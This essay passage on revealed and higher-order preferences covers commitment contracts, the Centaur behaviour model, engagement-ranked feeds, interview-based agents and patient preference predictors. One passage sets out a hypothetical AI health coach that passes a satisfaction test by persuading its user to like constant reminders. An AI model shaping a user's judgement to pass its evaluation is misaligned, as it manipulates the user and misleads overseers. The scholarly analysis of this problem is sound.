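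In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and gave some of them an app that let them limit their own future screen time. Access to the limits reduced use of social media and similar apps by about 16%. The researchers fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. They also found that people were partly unaware of these problems, so some participants who would have benefited from tighter limits presumably did not set them.

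### Signing up for the opposite as well

These results are easier to interpret if people accept a restriction only when they want it. Mariana Carrera and four co-authors tested this with 1,248 gym members in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022). They offered contracts that penalised members for going too seldom, with no financial advantage for signing. Many members signed, and the contracts made them exercise more. But the researchers also offered contracts that penalised going too often, and about half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less.

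A struggle with oneself probably doesn't explain both decisions. Some members may have misjudged what the contracts were worth to them, and others may have felt that the researchers wanted them to say yes. Take-up was also only weakly related to separate measures of inconsistency between members' plans and behaviour. When the researchers gave some members information that made them more aware of this inconsistency, their demand for the contracts fell, although people who know they have a problem should want more help with it.

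An observer can infer less from a signed commitment contract if some people sign any contract they are offered. If a contract attracted 30% of unwilling smokers and 2% of willing ones, as nicotine patches did in the earlier example, an observer who began at even odds would be about 94% sure that a smoker who signed was unwilling. Now suppose a fifth of each group would sign any contract, and the rest sign at the original rates. Then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 44% of unwilling smokers and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 21.6% of willing ones sign, and the observer should be only about 67% sure.

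Charging for the contract should deter some people who would otherwise sign out of politeness, which is a reason to give more weight to Schilbach's result than to take-up of a free offer. It also deters people who sincerely want the restriction but not at that price. Offering the opposite contract too, as Carrera and her co-authors did, is a better check, because people who accept whatever they are offered will take both.

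Some people who do want a restriction choose a bad one. John (2015), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered low-income people in the Philippines a savings account with regular instalments and let them set their own penalty for missing payments. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's summary, the account's average effect on savings was roughly three times that of an account that only restricted withdrawals. Yet 55% of clients defaulted and paid the penalty they had chosen. John argues that people with imperfect knowledge of their own preferences fail to foresee how they will behave under the contract. Defaulting is therefore weak evidence that a client never really wanted to save, because she may only have been wrong about what would make her do it.

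### Stopping the act and losing the desire

Ashraf and colleagues took their title from the story of Ulysses, or Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens sing without steering towards them. Some psychiatric patients similarly ask their doctors in advance to override refusals they expect to make while ill. Ulysses could have blocked his ears with wax, as he had his crew do, and never felt drawn to the song, but he preferred to hear it and put up with the longing.

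Ulysses' choice to be tied to the mast shows that he did not want to act on a desire he was going to have, but not that he wanted to be without the desire. Frankfurt's therapist, who wants to feel his patients' craving for a drug without taking any, would likewise be wise to lock the drug away so that he doesn't act on the craving. An observer who took every such restriction as a sign that the person rejected the desire itself would misread both men.

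The Gul–Pesendorfer formula does not distinguish the two wishes. Suppose a pill could remove Clara's craving by reducing v for the burger to 0. The menu with both dishes would then be worth 5 to her, the same as a menu with only the salad. She should therefore value the pill and the vegetarian restaurant equally, at 2 units each in the version where she resists and 3 each in the version where she gives in. Ulysses would pay to be restrained but refuse a pill that removed his desire, so the formula does not describe him.

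A drinker who asks for a drug that makes alcohol sicken him wants to be stopped from drinking. If he asks for one that dulls the craving, he is choosing whether to have the desire, which is much closer to a second-order preference. Researchers could therefore run a better test by offering smokers both kinds of drug and seeing which they take. Even then, some would want to lose the craving only because it interrupts their work, so their choice would not show whether they had anything against smoking.

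A restriction can change what someone does without giving him the will he wants. An unwilling smoker who has paid a friend never to offer him a cigarette abstains because he has nothing to smoke, and his desire to abstain may be as weak as before. He acted on his second-order volition once, when he made the arrangement, which has kept him from smoking each day since.

### Axioms for revealed meta-preferences

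If choosing a menu reveals only part of what someone thinks of her desires, another kind of choice might reveal the rest. Several economists have tried to state axioms, or formal conditions on choices, under which an observer could infer a meta-preference. In *Self-Control through Second-Order Preferences*, Nehring (2006) still used choices among menus and treated second-order preferences as a means of self-control. Others have looked at agreement within groups and at changes in a person's choices over time.

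Silva-Leander takes the first of these routes. One person's choices cannot reveal her meta-preference, since her private interest could explain them equally well. But he argues that a group's choices are more informative. Private interests differ and rarely all favor the same choice, whereas a shared reason applies to everyone in the group.

As a simplified case, suppose that a shared reason favours a new tax with probability 1/2, that each person's private interest independently favours it with probability 1/2, and that a person supports the tax if either one favours it. One person supports it with probability 1 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, so her support raises the probability that the shared reason favours it to (1/2) / (3/4), or about 67%. If two people both support it, the probability is 80%, and if five do, it is about 97%. Under Silva-Leander's more general Axiom of Revealed Meta-Preferences,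 the probability rises or stays the same as more people agree.

*Revealed Preferences with Plural Motives* (Silva-Leander and Seth, 2017) contains a later version of the theory. The theory may help with public budgets or declarations of rights, for which Silva-Leander intended it. It is little use to a surrogate, because other patients may not share a patient's wish to be bolder than she is, and a consensus among them would not be evidence of that wish.

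Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze (2023), in *Revealed deliberate preference change*, look instead at how one person's choices change. They describe each option by its attributes and assume that a person can decide which attributes affect her choices, but her underlying ranking of attributes stays fixed. Suppose an employer first judges job applicants only by gender and later only by experience. She has changed whether each of these two attributes affects her choices, so she could have chosen any of four combinations: gender alone, experience alone, both or neither. The observer infers that she ranks experience alone above the other three.

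Two axioms make this inference possible. The first requires that her preferences change only when the set of relevant attributes changes. The second requires that she not change her mind again about the same attributes unless her attitude to some other attribute has changed in the meantime. If the employer later dropped experience and went back to gender, and nothing else had changed, no meta-preference could explain both moves. A meta-preference could explain her switching from experience to education instead. Boissonnet and colleagues prove that someone's choices satisfy both axioms exactly when she behaves as if she ranked sets of relevant attributes and always moved to the best set available to her. The available sets depend on which attributes she has become aware of and can question.

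A meta-preference in this sense need not be one the person endorses. In one of their examples, two voters start with identical preferences. The first watches a debate, comes to admire a candidate's strong convictions, and then ignores news of his corruption because it would spoil her view of him. The second hears about the corruption first and ends up supporting the candidate's opponent. Each voter maximises a meta-preference for whichever attributes make her favourite look best, and few people would endorse that way of choosing a politician if they noticed themselves doing it.

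The theory also provides the least information about someone who has spent twenty years with a preference she dislikes, which is where a surrogate needs it most. If her preferences never change, an observer can suppose that she could not have adopted any others, and then every possible meta-preference fits her choices equally well. And because the theory treats each attribute as either relevant or irrelevant, it cannot easily describe a patient who thinks that safety matters but that she gives it too much weight.

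A third approach compares choices before and after someone thinks harder. In *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026), an observer sees a person choose normally and then choose again after a prompt that draws attention to one of two kinds of consequence. In the paper's example, a household can spend its spare money on a newer car or give more to charity, and the prompt draws its attention to the afterlife. The household need not change its choice, but under the main axiom any reversal must be towards the option that is better on the emphasised dimension.

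Suppose the household could also compromise by buying a cheaper car and making a smaller donation. It normally ranks the compromise first, the new car second and the large donation third. On the emphasised dimension, the large donation is best and the new car worst. Both rankings put the compromise above the new car, so the household must still prefer the compromise to the new car after the prompt. Its other two preferences could reverse. This leaves three of the six possible rankings, with either the compromise or the large donation at the top. The observer can therefore rule out the new car as the household's choice after reflection, but he cannot tell which of the other two options it will choose.

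Ertemel is right not to presume that the second choice corrects a mistake in the first. A cautious patient might become bolder after a prompt about the benefits of a risky treatment, or more cautious after one about its complications. Whoever chose the prompt would determine the direction of the change. To learn which choice she endorses, the observer would have to find out which prompt she would want to hear before deciding.

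### People who never restrict themselves

The smoking experiment shows why an observer should not treat a refused restriction as a sign of contentment. Of every 100 smokers who received the offer, 11 accepted and 89 refused. Suppose that 70 of the 100 were unwilling smokers, including all 11 who accepted. Then 59 of the 89 who refused were also unwilling, so learning that a smoker refused would lower the probability that he was unwilling only from 70% to about 66%.

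People refuse to restrict themselves for reasons that have little to do with endorsement. Some expect, perhaps wrongly, to resist temptation without help. Others want to keep their options open, as Kreps's diner does, because they cannot foresee what they will need. Many smokers have failed to quit so often that they expect to lose any deposit they stake on quitting. Someone may even refuse because his second-order volition is unusually strong. For example, a former drinker may refuse to lock up the alcohol in his house because he wants to stay sober by his own resolve.

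The cautious patient had few ways to restrict herself. She could not have bound herself to accept the next risky operation, because her doctors would have had to respect a refusal on the day as long as she had capacity. The lack of any such commitment in her twenty-year record is therefore almost no evidence that she was content with her caution. She might, however, have asked her sister to come to an appointment and talk her out of saying no. If the sister remembers such a request, it gives a surrogate stronger evidence of the patient's wish to overcome her caution than a tenth refusal would have given of her contentment with it.

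## What models learn from choices and from people's own words

If the cautious patient asked her sister to talk her out of refusing treatment, she did so in conversation, so a list of her treatments would not include the request. Developers have trained models on large records of choices and clicks, and have also given them interviews, questionnaires and dialogues in which people explain themselves. Models that also use people's words should be better at detecting what those people endorse. How much better depends on what developers ask and whether being asked changes people's answers.

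### Ten million choices

Centaur is a language model trained to predict human choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 10,681,650 choices that 60,092 people made in 160 psychological experiments. Each Psych-101 record is a transcript of one person's whole session, including the instructions, what appeared on the screen, each response and any points won. The fine-tuning scored the model only on the participants' responses, so it learned to predict what people did next rather than how experimenters word their instructions.

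Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They measured fit by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to what people did. Centaur averaged 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and a set of specialised psychological models 0.56. These scores correspond to geometric mean probabilities, for the response a person made, of about 64% for Centaur, 56% for Llama and 57% for the specialised models. Centaur also beat the specialised models when the story behind a task changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and when a third option was added to a game it had been trained on with two.

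Critics have asked how Centaur makes these predictions. People repeat and alternate their responses in regular ways, so a model can often guess the next key press from the previous ones. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of Centaur's advantage came from such regularities. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed the instructions from four tasks, and in another version replaced them with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted participants' choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, although less well than with the real instructions. Liu and Ding concluded that it does not truly understand instructions. But the transcripts still showed people pressing other keys, so disregarding the false order was the right way to predict their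 choices.

Oh and Gobet (2026) ran a better test in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*. They trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, then kept each person's choices in the transcript but substituted generic text for the details of what the person saw and the results they got. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and pushed them below chance, so they must have been using the content of the tasks as well as the pattern of responses. Models with about a billion parameters or fewer matched one with 70 billion on new participants in familiar experiments, but larger models did clearly better in unfamiliar experiments.

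Other critics accept the predictions but deny that they explain anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that comparing only outputs could make a system that thinks and one that does not seem equivalent. Oh and Gobet largely agree that such models are not theories of the mind, but value them as estimates of how much of people's behaviour in an experiment can be predicted.

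For higher-order preferences, what people were asked to do in the experiments matters more. Binz and colleagues built specialised models for tasks that cover most of the collection, including sorting shapes, remembering letters, gambling on cards and choosing between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. None of these tasks has people report what they think of their own preferences. The payment task comes closest, because many people regret being impatient, but someone who takes the early payment presses the same key whether or not she wishes she had waited.

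A successor collection, Psych-201, has data on 208,021 participants, including their ages, nationalities and answers to questionnaires. Researchers could add a question about whether participants approve of how they chose, as in the imagined survey of smokers.

### What users click and what they want

Recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media and video sites, learn from behaviour outside the laboratory. In April 2023, Twitter's program ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Ranking posts this way treats engagement as a revealed preference.

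Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan examined this assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They imagine a platform that tries to benefit its users but observes only their engagement. Each user in their model has an impulsive system, which keeps going when content is tempting, and a reflective one, which judges whether the time is well spent.

A simplified version with invented numbers illustrates the problem. Sam opens an app to see news of his friends. The first post is worth six minutes of his time, the rest are worth nothing, and each takes a minute to read. After each post, he reads the next one on impulse with probability p. On average, he reads 1/(1 − p) posts, so a visit is worth 6 − 1/(1 − p) minutes to him.

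| Chance of reading on (p) | Average minutes per visit | Value of the visit to Sam |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | +1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −4 |

Engineers who raised p from 0.5 to 0.8 would see Sam's visits more than double in length and might conclude that he liked the change. If they then raised it to 0.9, he would be better off deleting the app, and his engagement would fall to zero. In the fuller model, engagement also climbs steadily until users abruptly quit, so a platform that tracks only engagement would not learn of the problem until they left.

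Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for such a gap on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking program would have shown each user, plus the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. Comparing the two sets accounted for some people's choice to follow angry accounts.

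The tweets the program selected expressed more anger than the recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). In earlier experiments at Twitter, the ranking program had increased the time people spent there, but users did not prefer the political tweets it selected.

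This is good evidence that engagement differed from considered preferences on Twitter in early 2023, at least for politics. It is weaker evidence about higher-order preferences. A user who says she does not want to see more tweets like this one expresses a preference about what she is shown in future. She may think the tweets are bad for public debate, or she may dislike how eagerly she reads them, and only the second is an attitude to her own desire.

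Milli and colleagues also built a timeline from the tweets each user said they valued most. It contained less anger and hostility but may have favoured tweets that users already agreed with. Other researchers still use behavioural data but model when users return to a platform, on the theory that people come back to what they value on reflection. This approach would help with Sam, who eventually leaves, but it would wrongly imply that the unwilling smoker, who comes back to cigarettes every day, values smoking on reflection.

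### Scoring acts and endorsements separately

A model can have high overall accuracy and still miss every disowned preference. Suppose 1,000 people each choose between two options, and 150 of them disown the preference they act on. On reflection, those 150 would want to act on a preference for the other option. A model predicts all 1,000 choices correctly. If a developer treats its predictions as predictions of what people endorse, they will be right for 850 people, or 85%, and wrong for all 150 who disown their preference.

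The table compares this model with two others designed to identify the 150. When one of them flags a person as disowning her act, it predicts that she endorses the option she did not take.

| Model | Correct among the 150 | Correct among the 850 | Overall | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts acts only | 0 (0%) | 850 (100%) | 85% | 50% |
| Flags sparingly | 90 (60%) | 810 (95%) | 90% | 78% |
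| Flags freely | 120 (80%) | 595 (70%) | 71.5% | 75% |

By overall accuracy, the model that flags people freely is much the worst, although it finds four-fifths of those who disown what they do. The final column gives the two groups equal weight, and there the model that predicts only acts does no better than tossing a coin. In general, if a model flags a share r of the 150 and wrongly flags a share f of the 850, its overall accuracy is

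0.15r + 0.85(1 − f)

This exceeds 85% only if r is more than about 5.7 times f. A developer who cares only about overall accuracy therefore has good reason to leave most people unflagged. To distinguish the two orders of preference in a test, researchers would have to record what each person does, establish independently which option she endorses, keep that information from the model, and report results for the two groups separately.

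Establishing what people endorse is the difficult part, because their answers contain errors. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 people disown something they did, and that one answer in ten is wrong at random. Then 135 of the 150 will say they disown their act, but so will 85 of the other 850, so only 61% of the 220 who say so really do. If researchers ask again a month later and count only those who say so both times, they will have about 130 people, 93% of whom really disown what they did. This works only if the errors are independent, and someone who is embarrassed about smoking may give the same false answer twice.

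### Agents built from interviews

A two-hour interview gives a model far more information about a person than a list of choices does. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer ask 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions. They then gave each transcript to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to answer other questions as that person would. They reported that on the General Social Survey, which measures American attitudes, these agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

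The 85% figure is the agents' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer about 81% of the time. The agents matched a participant's answer about 69% of the time, and 69 divided by 81 is roughly 0.85. Dividing is reasonable because nobody should expect a model to predict a person's answers better than she can reproduce them herself. Agents that received only basic demographic facts scored about 71% on the same measure, so the interviews helped considerably.

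The measure covers what people say about topics such as politics, religion and trust. These are mostly first-order attitudes and beliefs, and an agent could reproduce all of them without any information about which desires a person disowns. But the interviews may contain that information. Someone talking about her life for two hours might well mention that she wishes she were braver. To find out whether the agents can use such remarks, researchers could test them on people who say they would give up one of their habits.

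Later tests of "digital twins", a common name among researchers for models of particular individuals, have been less encouraging. In the 19 studies reported in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built twins from people's answers to a large earlier survey and compared them with the same people on 164 outcomes. The correlation between a twin's answers and its human's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than the people's did. Detailed personal data helped to predict how people differed from one another, but did little to predict any one person's exact answers.

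Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used Psych-201 to test whether a few personal facts improve predictions of laboratory behaviour. Before each transcript, they put a short mock interview giving the person's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnosis and questionnaire scores, when available. This had almost no effect, with standardised differences between −0.02 and 0.02. Adding age made little difference even in developmental experiments, where behaviour is known to change with age.

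These results conflict less than they seem to. Park's interviews covered some of the same topics as the survey questions, whereas knowing that someone is 35 and went to university does little to predict which key she will press in a memory game. The transcripts in Psych-201 also included each person's earlier responses, which may already have provided most of the information that the person's age would have added. A surrogate should therefore expect more from a patient's own remarks about risk and regret than from a general profile of her, however long.

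The same study also compared base models, which developers train only to predict text, with chatbots made by training those models further to be useful assistants. In three families of open models, the chatbots almost always predicted human behaviour less well. The difference was small, but in one family, Qwen, it grew from 0.02 standardised units in an early generation to 0.16 in a recent one. One explanation Binz and colleagues offer is that training models to give correct answers removes the biases and shortcuts that people use.

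An assistant might therefore predict that a smoker will refuse a cigarette because refusing is sensible. In the 1,000-person test, this bias could improve its score on the 150 people with disowned preferences. But it would make the same prediction for a willing smoker, so the better score would reflect its developers' idea of good conduct rather than knowledge of what these people endorse.

People are also selective in what they write and say about themselves. In interviews and blog posts, they probably leave out the most about desires they are ashamed of, and they may profess attitudes that others admire. A model built on the assumption that every such remark is accurate would record many people as wanting to be braver, thinner and more patient, even if they have never seriously tried to change. A developer can check such remarks against the person's choices.

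### Reflective dialogue

A developer can help people work out what they think instead of relying on what they have already said. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a system that does this using GPT-3.5, which was already an old model by then. The system produces a personal reward model, a program that judges whether an AI agent's behaviour fits one person's values.

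In the main study, 21 participants watched a blue agent in a small grid world of orchards, apples and rubbish, and decided whether it was behaving respectfully. Each participant first commented on a varied set of examples. The language model then listed features the participant seemed to be relying on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and others they might consider. The participant said which of these mattered and why, and could revise their view. Next, the system selected the example for which its prediction was least certain, and the participant judged that too. The language model then used the entire conversation to estimate whether the participant would call the behaviour in a new case respectful.

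Participants then labelled 50 scenarios, and Blair and colleagues tested the models on 20 held out from training. The reflective system scored 68% on balanced accuracy, which gives respectful and disrespectful cases equal weight. A similar system without the reflective discussion scored 59%. In a second study, nine participants judged dilemmas in which a self-driving car must harm one group or another. The reflective system scored 65% and the non-reflective one 53%. A small neural network trained on 30 labelled examples from each person scored 59% in the first study and 79% in the second. Reflection seems to help most when people disagree about a value and have given few examples, though 30 participants is a small sample.

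Participants labelled the scenarios after their dialogue with the system, and several revised their idea of respect because of features it had suggested. Where the system's model matched their labels, it is therefore unclear whether it had captured a view they already held or one the system had helped to create. The rival system had to predict the same labels without having had that discussion. To find out whether the dialogue changes people's views or draws them out, researchers could randomly assign people to label the scenarios before or after it. A systematic difference between the two groups' labels would mean that the dialogue had changed their views, while a difference only in the model's accuracy would mean that it had drawn them out.

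Some influence of this kind may be welcome. A person who had never considered whether collecting rubbish was respectful might be glad that someone raised the question. But she would have more reason to trust the result if she had heard arguments on both sides and still agreed with it a week later.

### Predicting a preference or helping to form it

The way people are asked what they prefer often affects their answer. Kanwal and Tran (2026) review decades of evidence for this in *Constructive Alignment*. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, even though the odds are the same. Their preferences can also depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that eliciting a preference influences how it forms.

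Prediction can have a similar effect when people act on it. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, describes how a film service might become more accurate without learning anything. Suppose it recommends a type of film that a viewer only moderately enjoys. It could recommend something else, or it could keep recommending the same type until she grows to like it, since people tend to like what they see often. Its predictions improve either way, but in the second case they improve because the service has changed her preferences to fit them.

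A developer who wants to allow for this needs a way to specify which changes are acceptable. Kanwal and Tran represent a person's preferences at time t by θₜ, whose layers are passing wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. In their scheme, long-term commitments include higher-order preferences about what should govern one's actions. An AI system's actions can alter all of these layers, along with the person's beliefs and circumstances. A trajectory, τ, is the history of the interaction up to some final time T.

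They then define reflective endorsement by looking back from the end. A policy for the AI system is acceptable only if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

where D measures how dissatisfied the person is with what happened, judged by the preferences she has at time T, and ε is how much dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. D is high if she thinks that some readily available change would have made the history better.

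Suppose Maya uses an AI health coach for a year and afterwards rates the year 6 out of 10. She would have rated it 8 if the coach had sent fewer reminders, which it could easily have done. If the designers measure D as the difference between these ratings and set ε at 1, D is 2 and the coach fails. But if the coach had spent the year persuading her that constant reminders were good for her, she might have rated the year 8 even with all the reminders. D would then be 0, and the coach would pass because it had changed how she judged the year.

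Kanwal and Tran add a limit on influence to exclude such cases. They compare how Maya's preferences develop with the coach to how they would have developed under some baseline, and restrict both the total difference and the speed of change. Someone still has to choose the baseline, which might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Kanwal and Tran also require that the system not increase Maya's factual errors or put her immediate wants into lasting conflict with her values.

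This definition differs from Frankfurt's in two ways. First, Maya endorses or rejects a history rather than a desire, so she could be pleased with how her year went and still dislike her craving for sugar. Second, only her final self judges. If designers set T at the end of a strict diet, she may regret the diet, but if they set T a year later, she may be grateful for it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this dependence on the chosen time and leave open how anyone would measure D. Using the formula requires designers to state whose judgement counts, and when. Designers who use ordinary methods make the same choice without stating it. Ranking posts by engagement gives priority to what users want when they click, and training on people's ratings gives priority to how they feel afterwards.

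In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues call for "thick" models of value, which record more than preferences. A preference-matching model stores a ranking, such as "safe treatment over risky treatment", and succeeds if it ranks options as the person does. A thick model would also represent the values and social norms behind the person's choices. It would aim to distinguish lasting values from passing wants and to work out what those lasting values imply in situations new to them.

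Suppose one patient refuses an operation because she wants to be at her daughter's wedding next month, and another because he is frightened of hospitals and wishes he weren't. Both patients rank refusal first. A thick model would represent her refusal as serving something she cares about and his as the result of a fear he would like to overcome. It could then predict that she would endorse having the operation after the wedding, and that he might welcome help with his fear. This information is much closer to what a surrogate needs than the rankings are. Kanwal and Tran object that the proposal describes what coherent values should look like but includes no method for training a model to represent them. And since developers would probably learn such values by talking to people, thick models still have the problem that a conversation can create the value it records.

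### When there may be nothing yet to predict

Some preferences may not exist when a model tries to predict them. Villiger considers hard choices, in which two options are "on a par". The philosopher Ruth Chang introduced this term for options that can be compared even though neither is better and they are not equally good. Someone choosing between becoming a doctor and a philosopher may find that helping patients and pursuing truth are so different that neither career is better, yet she would not be content to decide by tossing a coin.

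Chang thinks people in this position can commit to an option. By putting herself behind some feature of a medical career, such as taking responsibility for others, a student gives herself a new reason to choose it. She can also drift into a career without standing behind anything about it. Villiger points out that it is hard to tell commitment from preference, or drifting from indifference, by looking at behaviour. If tennis and football are on a par for someone and she commits to tennis, she will choose tennis next time, as she would if she had always preferred it. If she drifts, she may play either, as she would if she were indifferent.

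A model could still forecast which sport she will commit to, perhaps from what her friends play. But it would be predicting a decision, not reporting a preference she already has. The difference matters if someone else acts on the forecast. A parent who enrolled the student in medical school because a model gave her a 70% chance of committing to medicine would have made the commitment for her. Villiger suggests that developers could program AI systems to flag cases in which the values at stake differ in kind and neither is clearly more important. A conversation with a language model might then help her commit, by prompting her to find her own reasons or by offering one that she recognises and adopts. In his view, simply accepting the model's answer would not count as committing, because she would not be acting on her own reason.

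Villiger is more pessimistic about transformative choices. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and may also change what they value. Before having a child, a woman does not know what being a parent would be like for her. Villiger argues that data about her would not close this gap. A prediction would rest either on other people's experience of parenthood or on her experience of something else. For example, a model might notice that she watches many videos of babies, but to infer that she would value parenthood, it would need to know how other people who watch them feel about it. Or it might learn from her past that she usually enjoys whatever she writes about warmly, but none of that evidence would concern parenthood.

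Villiger adds that major medical decisions are often transformative too, which makes the argument relevant to programs that predict patients' choices. The argument is stronger as a claim about whose values guide a decision than as an objection to prediction, because a forecast based on other people can still be accurate. If a woman deciding whether to have children finds out that nine in ten people like her were glad they did, she has learned something useful. But the forecast cannot give her a preference of her own about a life she does not yet understand.

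But she may already have a higher-order preference. Paul suggests that people can make transformative choices by asking whether they want to discover who they would become, rather than estimating how much they would enjoy it. A woman can want to find out what she would care about as a parent without knowing what that would be. This is a preference about her future preferences, and she can hold it and tell people about it before she becomes a parent. Similarly, the cautious patient could not have known what life would be like after a risky operation, but she could have told her sister whether she wanted to become someone willing to find out.

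## Programs that predict what an incapacitated patient would choose

Doctors ask relatives to decide for patients who lack capacity partly because relatives may have heard things that no hospital recorded, as the cautious patient's sister had. But relatives often guess wrong, even when they try to decide as the patient would. Since 2007, medical ethicists have therefore proposed programs to predict the patient's choice, at first from surveys of other people and more recently from the patient's own writings. Researchers have tested early versions by checking how often the predictions match people's choices in imagined situations. A good score is evidence that a program can predict first-order preferences, but much weaker evidence that it can tell which of those preferences a patient endorses.

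### How well relatives predict

An unconscious patient cannot say what she wants, so researchers test how well surrogates predict the choices of patients who still have capacity. They describe an imagined illness to a patient, ask which treatments she would want, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answers. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and dependent on a breathing machine. After a few months, she is unlikely to wake, and the researchers ask whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

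*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports the combined results of 16 studies, which put 151 scenarios to 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted the patients' choices about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did no better than next of kin whom the law appointed by default. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies about cognitive impairment, reports a similar median accuracy of 71%, with a range of 33% to 100%.

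It is unclear whether talking beforehand makes surrogates more accurate. Shalowitz and colleagues found that explicit discussion of treatment preferences did not, and *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites research in which such discussions only made surrogates less likely to say they did not know. But two small studies in the dementia review found that talking helped. In one, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were on average 29% more accurate. In the other, with 60 pairs, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about her values with a researcher.

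*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that surrogates can mispredict a patient's choice because the two differ in how much risk they are willing to take. Suppose a cautious patient wishes she were bolder, and her less cautious sister predicts that she would accept a risky operation. If the patient says she would refuse it, researchers will record an error, even though the sister's answer matches the preference the patient wishes she had.

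### Predicting from what other people want

Shalowitz and colleagues also showed that a rule that takes no account of who the patient is can do as well as surrogates. It predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if the treatment offers at least a 1% chance of a life in which she can reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise she does not. The rule reflects surveys that suggested most Americans think being permanently unable to reason, remember or communicate is no better than death. In one survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

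In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are well above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.

Two ways of predicting patients' choices can be equally accurate but make different mistakes. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 78 want what most people want and the other 22 want the opposite. The numbers for surrogates below are invented.

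| | Right about the 78 | Right about the 22 | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that predicts the majority's choice | 78 | 0 | 78 |
| Surrogates | 66 | 12 | 78 |

The rule predicts the wrong choice for every patient whose preference is in the minority. Surrogates who are equally accurate overall could still be much better guides for a patient whose family knows her views are unusual.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a full proposal, the patient preference predictor. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, the surveys would record which treatments people would want, their age, gender, religion, education and other characteristics, and their health, general attitudes and relevant experiences. When a patient lost capacity, a clinician would enter the patient's details and medical situation, and the program would output the probability that the patient would want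 a given treatment.

Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use that number. It could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives. It could be a "weak default", which doctors follow unless a surrogate objects. Or it could be a "strong default", which they follow unless there is compelling reason to think the prediction contradicts the patient's values. Under a strong default, what the sister remembers might be such a reason, so even if the program had no information about endorsement, someone else could supply it.

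The first machine-learning version came eleven years later, in Georg Starke and colleagues' *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). The researchers used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, a second used data that health records are likely to contain, and a third added richer information about the individual's preferences. The researchers trained each model on four-fifths of the sample and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every fifth. Average accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three models predicted more accurately than the participants' partners.

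The comparison with partners is the most informative result because it involves the same question and people from the same sample. The small gap between 70.6% and the 68% in the older studies means little, since those studies asked about other situations. The prediction was also limited to a hypothetical choice about one treatment. A participant who wanted resuscitation might also have wished she were less afraid of dying, but a model could predict every choice correctly without any information about that wish.

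### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues begin their 2024 proposal with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state six months after her heart stopped. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population-based program might find that most young women with her background would not want it to, but S may be an exception, and her own writings might show that.

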